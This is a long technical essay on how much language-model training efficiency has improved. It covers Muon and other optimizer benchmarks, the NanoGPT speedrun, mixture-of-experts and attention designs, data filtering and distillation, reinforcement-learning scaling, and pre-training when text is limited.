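Computing U and V exactly at every step would take too long. Muon approximates UVᵀ using only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. It scales M down so that no strength exceeds one, and then applies this formula to the result, X, five times:

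X ← 3.4445·X − 4.7750·(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315·(XXᵀ)²X

The directions stay the same, and each strength s becomes 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. The table follows three patterns through the five rounds.

| Round | Strong pattern | Medium pattern | Weak pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
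| 5 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The strong pattern starts out 90 times as strong as the weak one, and they end up about equal. The final strengths are nearer 0.7 than 1, but this matters little because the learning rate sets the size of the step. Muon treats only the matrices inside the network this way, and AdamW still updates the other parameters, such as those that represent the vocabulary.

For a square matrix of width n, the five rounds need about 30n³ operations, while ordinary training needs 6n² per token. With T tokens in a batch, the rounds therefore increase compute by a fraction 5n/T. At a width of 4,096 and four million tokens per batch, the increase is about half a per cent.

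The overhead can be far higher in very small experiments. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 18 and 34 million parameters with only 4,096 tokens per batch. For the larger model, which has a width of 384, the formula gives an overhead of 47 per cent. Muon reached a lower test loss in every comparison on equal data, but its optimizer step took up more than half of the training time, and AdamW had the lower average loss when both had equal time. The team warns against applying the timing result to larger models or better code. Wen and colleagues cite work that brought the overhead of such methods below 10 per cent.

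Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, was trained with a version of Muon that keeps training stable by shrinking the query and key weights when attention scores grow too large. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion parameters, also uses Muon. These models show that Muon works at the largest scales. Hardly anyone can afford to train such a model a second time with AdamW to measure how much Muon saves, so the evidence on savings comes from much smaller models.

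### Ten rivals against a well-tuned AdamW

Wen and colleagues suspected that many reported gains came from weak baselines. Several optimizer papers had compared their method with AdamW at the settings published for GPT-3 in 2020. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW twice as fast for a model of about 100 million parameters. Researchers who tuned a new optimizer but not AdamW could therefore report a twofold speedup even if the new optimizer was no better than a tuned AdamW.

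Giving two optimizers the same settings can still make a comparison unfair. The best weight decay is about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value handicaps at least one of them. Wen's team tuned all eleven optimizers separately. For models of 130, 300 and 520 million parameters, they varied one setting at a time, kept the best value, and repeated this until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. A full search would have taken too much compute for most runs with 1.2 billion parameters, so they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller models. They trained models for one to eight times the Chinchilla length of 20 tokens per parameter.

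To measure speed, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would have needed to match a rival's loss. Because the model size is the same, the ratio of AdamW's tokens to the rival's is close to a compute-equivalent gain, apart from the compute used by the optimizer itself.

No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Methods that adjust each parameter separately, as AdamW does, were on average less than 1.2 times as fast. The best methods were Muon, Kron and SOAP, which work on whole matrices and were about 1.3 times as fast in models of up to 520 million parameters. SOAP runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system derived from past gradients. The SOAP paper had tuned its baseline independently, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 was the smallest of the ten claims and the closest to the measured gain.

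At 1.2 billion parameters, the speed-up of Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1 times, and they were no longer clearly faster than NAdamW, a small modification of Adam from 2016. On ten benchmarks, models of this size trained on 193 billion tokens averaged 67.2 per cent with AdamW and 67.0 with Muon. Wen's team also extrapolated scaling laws fitted to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. That prediction deserves little weight because it depends on a small difference between two curves extended well beyond the data. At a fixed model size, however, the gains of the matrix methods grew with the number of training tokens.

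### Why a second benchmark ranked them differently

In the same month, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, reported a similar test with a different ranking. They trained 2,900 models, with up to 720 million parameters, and ranked optimizers by final loss. At the largest size, AdEMAMix and MARS had the lowest final losses. AdEMAMix adds a much slower running average of the gradients to AdamW, and MARS reduces the noise in the gradients. SOAP beat AdamW in runs up to the Chinchilla length but lost to it in longer ones. Muon did well only in a version that applied weight decay to all parameters.

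Wen's team had also tested MARS, which performed worse than Muon and SOAP, but they had not tested AdEMAMix. They attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of at most about 0.1 million tokens, where gradients are noisy and extra averaging helps. Wen's team used batches of at least 0.4 million tokens.

This can't explain the results at 720 million parameters, where Semenov's team used a million tokens per batch. Wen's team point to learning rates as the explanation for those results. Semenov's team based their learning rates partly on smaller models and used values between 0.001 and 0.002, while Wen's team usually found 0.004 to 0.008 best when they searched at 520 million parameters.

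Semenov and colleagues found that whether SOAP or AdamW performed better depended on the weight decay, on how far the learning rate fell by the end of training, and on an extra term that some code bases add to the loss. Both benchmarks still support the claim that several methods beat AdamW under some realistic conditions.

### Whether the gains shrink as models grow

A gain that falls from 1.4 times to 1.1 times as models grow tenfold would probably disappear in the largest models. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that poor settings at the larger sizes caused the decline.

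How the right learning rate changes with a layer's width depends on the optimizer. AdamW changes every weight by about the learning rate, η. In a layer with n inputs, these changes can add up to a change of about ηn in the output, so η has to fall in proportion to 1/n as the layer gets wider. Muon's step UVᵀ never makes its input longer, so it changes the output by about η at any width. Its learning rate can therefore stay constant for the square matrices inside the network. Scaling it by 1/n, as for AdamW, makes the steps too small in a large model.

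Qiu's team found that Muon, SOAP and the related Shampoo kept a gain of about 1.4-fold from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they scaled each optimizer by a rule suited to it. When they scaled Muon by AdamW's rule, its gain at 1.4 billion dropped below 1.1-fold. Small errors in tuning matter because loss falls slowly with compute. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a loss 0.5 per cent too high is equivalent to wasting about 10 per cent of the compute, as much as the gain Wen's team measured at their largest model size.

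Qiu and colleagues do not fully refute the earlier benchmark. Wen's team fitted a separate rule for each optimizer's settings rather than copying AdamW's to Muon. But they described a full check of the extrapolated settings at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW, so a tuning error for Muon remains possible. Qiu's comparison covered only runs at the Chinchilla length and left the optimizer's operations out of the compute count.

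Wen's group then proposed a remedy of its own. In modern Transformers, normalisation makes the overall size of many weight matrices almost irrelevant, so only their direction matters. Each update tends to make a matrix larger and weight decay makes it smaller, until the two balance. The resulting size decides how far a step turns the matrix, because the same step turns a large matrix less than a small one. Weight decay therefore controls the speed of learning indirectly. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, control it directly with a method called Hyperball:

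W ← R·norm(W − ηR·norm(u))

Here u is the step that Muon, Adam or another optimizer would take, norm divides a matrix by its size, and R is the matrix's initial size. With η = 0.01, each step turns the matrix by at most about 0.6 degrees.

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball gained 20 to 30 per cent over AdamW, compared with about 10 per cent for ordinary Muon, and the gain grew with longer training. The best learning rate also changed much less with width and depth, which makes tuning errors in large models less likely. At 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, its final loss was 0.04 below AdamW's. AdamW would need about 1.7 times as many tokens to close that gap, based on Hoffmann's constants. This estimate is rough because the constants come from different text and the researchers picked the settings for both runs by hand.

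| Test | Model size | Speed-up over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix methods, Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 130 million | up to 1.4 |
| The same | 300 to 520 million | about 1.3 |
| The same | 1.2 billion | about 1.1 |
| Muon with its own scaling rule, Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | about 1.4 |
| Muon with AdamW's scaling rule, Qiu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | below 1.1 |
| Muon with Hyperball, Wen and colleagues, 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1.2 to 1.3 |

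All of these results are consistent with a real gain of 10 to 40 per cent at around a billion parameters. Much of the apparent decline in the gain as models grow probably came from how researchers set the learning rate and weight decay. No controlled test covers models near the size of Kimi K2, so the gain at that size could be larger or could have disappeared.

Weak baselines are still a problem in 2026. Xin re-examined a variant of Muon in which weight decay fades as the learning rate falls. When both used the same settings, ordinary Muon needed 1.52 times as much compute as the variant. After Xin tuned both, it needed 1.03 times as much. The remaining advantage appeared in all four repeat runs and increased with model size. But the evidence that it grows with scale is thin, because the largest model used only 15 million parameters per token and the two larger sizes had one run per setting.

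### When a lower loss gives a worse model

Nearly all of these tests compare optimizers by the model's loss at the end of pre-training. Developers then fine-tune the model, which teaches it new tasks but also makes it forget some of what it knew. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared Muon and AdamW after fine-tuning. They trained models of 30 to 600 million parameters with each optimizer and fine-tuned them on four data sets, in about 29,000 runs.

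When each optimizer was tuned for the lowest pre-training loss, Muon's models always had a lower loss than AdamW's before fine-tuning. Muon's models also did better after fine-tuning if they had been pre-trained on little text, but with enough text, AdamW's models learned the new task better and forgot less. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at only 10 for the largest. A 600-million-parameter model trained at the usual Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would therefore do better with AdamW, at least for that task.

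Li's team attribute the reversal to how far a model scores the right token above the wrong ones. For each prediction, they subtract the average score of the wrong tokens from the score of the right one, then divide by the standard deviation of the wrong scores. If the right token scores 10 and the wrong ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 4. Fine-tuning disturbs all the scores, and a high ratio makes it harder for a wrong token to overtake the right one. Models trained with Muon had the higher ratio after training on little text, while those trained with AdamW had the higher ratio after training on a lot. A proof for a much simpler memory model, after a single training step, gives a similar result.

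Production models are far larger and have longer later stages of training, so it's unclear whether the reversal affects them. If it does, a speed-up measured on pre-training loss overstates Muon's value to developers. Newer benchmarks have begun to measure more than final loss. *OmniOpt* (2026) also compares running time, memory and how well an optimizer's advantage carries over to long texts and other architectures.

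### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that rewards any change that makes training faster. It is based on NanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact program for training models like GPT-2. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 processors to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text in as little time as possible. The starting time in 2024 was 45 minutes, and 21 separate changes had cut it to about three minutes by early 2025.

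The changes affected almost every part of the program, including the optimizer, the embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens), attention, the precision of the arithmetic and the code. Some had nothing to do with how the model learns. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, notes, for example, that installing a newer version of PyTorch, the underlying software library, gave a 9 per cent gain.

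Another track of the contest separates better optimizers from faster code. It fixes the model and the data and counts training steps instead of minutes. Wen and colleagues report these results in their 2026 paper, all at a loss just under 3.28:

| Optimizer | Steps | Speed relative to AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 5,625 | 1.00 |
| AdamW's update with Hyperball | 4,875 | 1.15 |
| Muon, tuned | 3,325 | 1.69 |
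| NorMuon, a refinement of Muon | 3,250 | 1.73 |
| KL-SOAP, a SOAP variant, with Hyperball | 3,125 | 1.80 |

Muon's advantage is larger here than in the benchmarks. But the AdamW result comes from a single run, and contestants may have put less effort into tuning it. The best method since Muon needs only 6 per cent fewer steps. If the optimizer also accounts for a factor of about 1.7 in the main contest, all the other changes together account for a factor of almost nine.

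There is a limit to how much faster code can help, because no program can use more than 100 per cent of a processor's capacity. A program that already uses 40 per cent can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from running the same arithmetic more efficiently. Gains from lower precision are also limited, since a number needs at least one bit. The contest also starts from a fixed, fairly simple program, so a fifteenfold gain there doesn't imply that a laboratory with a large engineering team could find a similar one.

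Karpathy's later project nanochat combines all of these kinds of gain. It trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The forum post roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from faster code, 5 from the learning procedure and 8 from better data. These are guesses by someone who disclaims expertise in the field, but they illustrate how little of a large fall in cost may come from the learning procedure itself.

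### Mixture-of-experts models

Architectures have had fair tests too. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google rebuilt many published changes to the Transformer in a single code base and found that most did not meaningfully improve it. Most of the changes that did help either were minor or had been developed in that same code base, so the benefits may have depended on implementation details. Mixture-of-experts layers, one of the changes that helped, have since become common in the largest models.

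An ordinary Transformer layer contains a small network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A component called the router gives every expert a score g for the current token x. The layer runs the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

y = x + g₁·E₁(x) + g₂·E₂(x) + …

Training adjusts the router and the experts together. The compute per token depends only on the parameters the token passes through, so the model can store a great deal without using all of it on every token. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Training it therefore takes roughly a thirtieth of the operations per token that an ordinary network of the same size would need.

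The count of operations leaves out memory and communication. The machines have to hold all the experts in memory, usually spread over many processors, and pass tokens between those processors. The router may also learn to send too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others with too little training, so developers add a correction that spreads the tokens more evenly.

Estimates of the compute-equivalent gain from mixture-of-experts models already ranged from 2 to 20, depending on scale and baseline. The forum post suggests raising the lowest estimate to about 3, because it left out refinements to the experts in DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model. A fair comparison is harder than for optimizers, because a mixture-of-experts model can match an ordinary model in compute or in memory but not in both. The design is therefore more useful to a developer who is short of processors than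 to one who is short of memory.

Noam Shazeer and colleagues published a sparse mixture-of-experts layer for language models in 2017, the same year the Transformer was introduced. For several years afterward, most of the best-known large models, including GPT-3 and Chinchilla, did not use it. Developers can evidently leave a twofold gain unused for years when it requires difficult engineering, and other published ideas may be unused now for the same reason.

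### Attention that needs less memory

Attention has changed mainly to make long texts practical to process. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new one. In the original Transformer, every attention head has its own keys and values. A hypothetical model might have 60 layers and 128 heads per layer, with each key and each value a list of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, the keys and values for a text of 100,000 tokens would take up 393 gigabytes, several times the memory of one H100.

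| Kind of attention | What each layer stores per token | Memory for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Keys and values for 128 heads: 32,768 numbers | 393 GB |
| Grouped-query | Keys and values for 8 groups of heads: 2,048 numbers | 25 GB |
| Latent | One compressed list: 512 numbers | 6 GB |
| Multi-query | Keys and values shared by all heads: 256 numbers | 3 GB |

Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, made the model's predictions worse. Grouped-query attention recovered some of the lost quality by sharing keys and values only within groups of heads. DeepSeek's latent attention, introduced in 2024, stores a short summary for each token and uses learned matrices to rebuild separate keys and values for every head. According to the forum post, these later designs regained most of the lost quality while keeping memory use low.

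Compression saves memory, but the model still compares every token with all earlier ones. Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons. In one version, which DeepSeek has used since 2025, a small scoring step picks the earlier tokens most likely to matter, and full attention runs only on those. For 100,000 tokens, ordinary attention makes about 5 billion comparisons per head. If each token attends to at most 2,000 others, that falls to about 200 million. The scoring step still processes every pair, but with much less arithmetic for each.

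These designs do little to reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss on short passages, which is the usual measure of progress. They are useful for tasks such as reading a large code base or working through a long chain of reasoning, for which the original design needed too much compute. The forum post describes them as probably very important but gives no figure for their benefit.

It guesses that all improvements to the rest of the learning procedure since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, total less than a factor of ten, or about 30 per cent a year. This is the product of about 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for a group of smaller refinements and 2 for everything else. The optimizer tests are consistent with this estimate, since the best new method in years gained at most a factor of 1.4 in the controlled benchmarks. The 3 for mixture-of-experts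 is the weakest part of the estimate, because some studies have found that the gain grows with compute. If it keeps growing, the total for the largest models could be well above ten.

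## Better data and reinforcement learning as training methods

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that the learning procedure has improved less than tenfold since 2018. This leaves out changes to the training text and to most of the training after pre-training, either of which can make a model much better with almost no change to the network.

A network begins with random parameters, so all of its abilities come from training. Training a network with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token, whether the token comes from a physics textbook or a page of spam. If a model learns nothing useful from half of its training set, a developer can remove that half and get the same result with half the compute. Loss is a poor measure of such gains because a model will have a low loss on the kind of text it was trained on, such as textbooks, and a high loss on other kinds, such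 as forum posts. Researchers therefore compare data sets by testing the trained models on questions, and their results depend on which questions they choose.

### Filtering and mixing web text

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) fixed the network and the training settings at each of five sizes and changed only the text. The text came from 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens, in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A program extracted the readable text from each page's code, simple rules discarded obvious junk, and another step removed duplicates. A small classifier, trained on examples of good and bad text, then scored each remaining document, and only the highest-scoring ones stayed. The finished set held 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the original.

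Extracting text afresh from Common Crawl, rather than using the ready-made text it supplies as most open data sets had, raised the average score on 22 tasks by at least 2.5 points. The classifier used to select text mattered more. Depending on its details, models with 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens scored from 35 to 44 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. The best classifier was simple, based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Human judgments of quality were of limited use for finding text that helps a model.

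Trained on the best data, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 5 points higher on MMLU than Meta's Llama 2 of the same size, using one seventh of the compute. A longer run on 2.6 trillion tokens reached 64 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. These comparisons isolate the effect of data less well than the ones between classifiers, because Meta's models differed in more than their training data.

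Developers can do much of this work on small models, which take less compute to train. When Li and colleagues compared ten data sets, the scores of 400-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.84 with those of 7-billion-parameter models. For 3-billion-parameter models, the correlation was 0.98. This pattern may not hold for the largest models. *pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that large models can tolerate some low-quality data, while small models have little capacity to spare for it. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a long training run has to repeat it dozens of times.

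Mixing means choosing the proportions of web pages, code, encyclopaedia articles and other sources. Adding reputable sources doesn't guarantee a better model. In the DataComp-LM tests, RefinedWeb, which contains only filtered web pages, beat two collections that also included sources such as Wikipedia. *pretraining progress is mostly data* found that the Pile, which mixes 22 sources, including patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. The test questions were fairly easy English multiple-choice ones, though, and patents probably don't help much with those. A test on legal work might have favoured the Pile.

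### Synthetic text and distillation

A developer who runs short of good text can have a model write more. The model might restate an encyclopaedia article as questions and answers, or write maths problems with solutions that a program checks. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists rephrasing among recent improvements and says it works better than repeating the original text. A model trained on five wordings of a fact gains less from memorising any one of them, so rephrasing can help even though it adds no facts. Shifting the digits helped Karpathy's network in the same way.

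In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger. Suppose a text reads "She sat down on the" and the next word is "sofa". Ordinary training only raises the probability of "sofa". The teacher might give "sofa" 40 per cent, "chair" 30 and "floor" 15. A student trained to match these probabilities learns from one example what it would otherwise have to infer from many.

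DistilBERT, an early example, is a smaller copy of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and about 3 per cent of the training compute. If we ignore the small loss of performance, that is a compute-equivalent gain of over 30.

The figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, BERT. If training BERT took 100 units of compute, DistilBERT took another 3, so the first small model required 103. Training ten such students would bring the total to 130, or 13 per student, and reduce the gain to a factor of about 8. Synthetic text also depends on earlier compute when a larger model writes it. An estimate of progress that counts only the student's compute will show a large gain in efficiency, although part of that gain comes from compute used earlier.

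### Millidge's argument about data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He considers its architecture and training set-up practically identical to those of Llama 2, from 2023, but thinks that matching its performance with Llama 2's data would take orders of magnitude more compute. He also points to how much AI laboratories spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from the laboratories as far as he could tell. The laboratories pay doctors and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and they buy replicas of websites such as Amazon for models to practise on.

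Part of the improvement Millidge describes is narrow. Qwen3 learned from huge amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks, and he compares it to a child whose parents have drilled it for one exam since birth. He thinks Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008 than Qwen3 does. Few users care about those posts, but the same data can therefore look like a thousandfold gain on one test and a loss on another.

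Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence. Epoch AI finds synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of his case but isn't sure the numbers support it, because some studies tried to exclude both and still found very fast progress. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* reports a gain of more than 10 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, without synthetic data or distillation. This is weak evidence against Millidge, since filtering and mixing the data could account for some of the gain.

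He proposed a test that could prove him wrong, in which an old and a new recipe are each trained on both old and new text with the same compute. If the new recipe did nearly as well with the old text as with the new, data could not have been the main cause. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports such an experiment with seven recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, and a data set from each of the same years. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and the newer recipes a gain of 3.7.

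This supports Millidge, but the comparison leaves out the largest known improvements to the models. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and OLMo-2 has no mixture-of-experts layers. The experimenters also chose the best model size for every combination, which removes any gain from the Chinchilla correction. On the data side, they tested no synthetic or expert-written data. The two gains also can't simply be multiplied. Their product is 44, but the post's yearly figure for replacing both recipe and data at once comes to only about 15 over six years.

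Experiments that measure loss may miss much of the benefit of better data. The forum comment *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data* points out that Gundlach and colleagues appear to have measured loss on pre-training text, whereas better data is likely to show up mainly in performance on tasks. Their small estimates for most inventions therefore don't show how much data contributed. I think better data has improved small models more than changes to the Transformer have since 2019, but the question is open for the largest models.

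### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text that already exists. Reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known results or programming tasks with tests. The model writes out several solutions to each problem step by step, and the program gives each one a reward r, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the common method, the score of attempt i is

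advantage(i) = r(i) − average r for that problem

Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. If a model's success rate is 1 in 1,000, 16 attempts at each problem would produce at least one right answer on only 1.6 per cent of problems, compared with 81 per cent if the rate is 1 in 10. Millidge thinks the method began to work when it did partly because pre-trained models had become good enough to earn some reward, and he gives much of the credit to better data.

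The result was the reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in 2024. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) estimated how much more pre-training compute OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pre-training compute for a series of GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and around 10 times as much on two sets of maths problems. A comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave multiples between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of 10.

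Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could roughly separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking for longer. Each accounted for about half of the gain, which would mean a factor of about 3 from each, since gains multiply. The training share still includes some effect of longer output, because the newer model generally wrote two to three times as many tokens as the old one. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20, and whoever runs the model pays for those tokens every time.

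The estimate also assumes that o1 grew out of GPT-4o and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has confirmed in detail. The gain varied widely across benchmarks, and about a tenth showed no improvement, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken. Reasoning training works best on questions with clear right answers, which most benchmarks use, so the average gain probably overstates the benefit for ordinary work.

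Other evidence for a large effect is indirect. Epoch AI's *frontier ai capabilities accelerated* reports that an index of the best models' abilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The speedup roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, but it began some months before o1's release.

### How details of the method change the curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 processor-hours on finding out which details of reinforcement learning matter. They measured the pass rate R, the share of attempts that are correct on maths problems held back from training, and fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

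R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, a run has made 10 per cent of the gain at a third of M and 90 per cent at three times M. A better method can raise the ceiling or only reduce the compute needed to approach it.

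| Change, tested on a model with 8 billion parameters | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different formula for the update | Much higher ceiling |
| Larger batches, or longer chains of thought | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Generating new attempts without waiting for each update | Similar ceiling, reached sooner |
| Three ways of scaling the advantage | Almost no difference |

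More precise arithmetic improved the result by fixing a numerical fault. Developers use one program to generate attempts quickly and another to train the model, and the two round their numbers differently. Each update depends on the ratio of the probabilities that the two programs give the same token, so small rounding errors distort what the model learns. Using 32-bit numbers for the model's last layer in both programs removed most of the problem. Someone who studied only the uncorrected curve could have mistaken 0.52 for the limit of what reinforcement learning could do with that model.

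Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, which reached a higher pass rate than four published recipes even though all of its parts already existed. They then reversed its choices one at a time, in runs of 16,000 processor-hours. Most of these changes had little effect on the ceiling and mainly affected speed. Even the arithmetic fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the recipe was in place, although it still helped a larger one. The gains from the separate choices overlap, much as the gains from refinements of the Transformer did when Gundlach and colleagues reverted them.

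A curve fitted to the first 50,000 processor-hours of their longest run closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling itself is harder to establish. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the curve usually flattens only late, beyond the budget of most experiments, and that a formula with no ceiling at all,

R(C) = R₀ + b·log(C/C₀)

fits the observed range about equally well. Both formulas predicted maths results reliably up to twice the fitted compute, but were less dependable for coding and planning. A pass rate can't exceed 1, so the second formula must fail eventually, but a short run can't show where.

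### New abilities or old ones

Reinforcement learning could be a new kind of training method, or mainly a way to make a model use abilities it already had. The case for the second view starts from the fact that reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions the model itself has produced. A model that solves a problem in 10 per cent of its attempts has an 81 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If training raised its success rate on a single attempt to 81 per cent, its benchmark score would rise enormously, yet the original model might have been able to write every solution. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* similarly explains the scaling curves as selection among competing strategies.

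The amounts of compute also suggest that reinforcement learning depends a good deal on what pre-training has already supplied. Khatri and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used about 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, which seems little for learning to reason from nothing. In their own experiments, a larger model with 16 experts had a much higher performance ceiling than an 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

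However, Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, which trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 16,000 processor-hours and reported solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. Long training makes this plausible. If each update raises the odds of a good strategy by 1 per cent, a strategy that first appears in one attempt out of a thousand will appear in half of all attempts after about 700 updates. The longest run in the ScaleRL experiments made 7,400 updates. Once the strategy is common, the model produces variations on it that the original model would practically never have written, and training can select among those.

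I think short reinforcement learning runs mostly bring out abilities a model already has. Long runs can probably go further, but the evidence for this is thin because it comes from one small model. Both count as better training, because the developer gets a more capable model for little extra training compute. The gains from bringing out existing abilities end once the model uses them reliably, while the gains from building new strategies on old ones have no such obvious limit.

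### Learning more from a fixed stock of text

According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the compute that developers use for pre-training has been growing about fourfold a year, while the text on the web has been growing by about 3 per cent. Kim, Kotha and colleagues therefore looked for the best model that a developer could train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. Developers who run short of text usually train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes were almost as good as new text, after which the benefit fell quickly.

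Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, too many passes over the text or too many parameters made a model memorise it and do worse on new passages. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The main remedy was stronger weight decay. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the customary 0.1. With that change, the loss always fell as models grew, smoothly approaching 3.43.

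They also tried an ensemble, a group of models trained separately from different random starts. The ensemble averages its members' scores to predict each token. Three models of 300 million parameters together did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The table gives the saving in data, or how many times more text the standard recipe would need to do as well.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Estimated saving at the limit | Largest saving measured |
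|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The measured figures are more reliable than the estimated limit for ensembles, which comes from extending one set of curves to infinitely many models and then another to infinitely large ones. An ensemble takes more compute to run than a single model, but distillation removes most of the extra compute. A 300-million-parameter student kept 83 per cent of the benefit of eight teachers of the same size. A student trained on real text mixed with text generated by one teacher of its own size beat that teacher. Distillation can therefore improve on the teacher when text is scarce, which the DistilBERT example did not show.

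The team also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three maths benchmarks, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. Part of that saving probably reflects a weak baseline. Smaller batches alone raised the average for a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5, and the 73-billion-token run didn't use them.

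The NanoGPT Slowrun, run by Q Labs, is a public contest on the same problem. It reverses the rules of the speedrun by limiting contestants to 100 million tokens of web text but letting them use as much compute as they like. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. Reaching this tenfold reduction in data had taken a few weeks.

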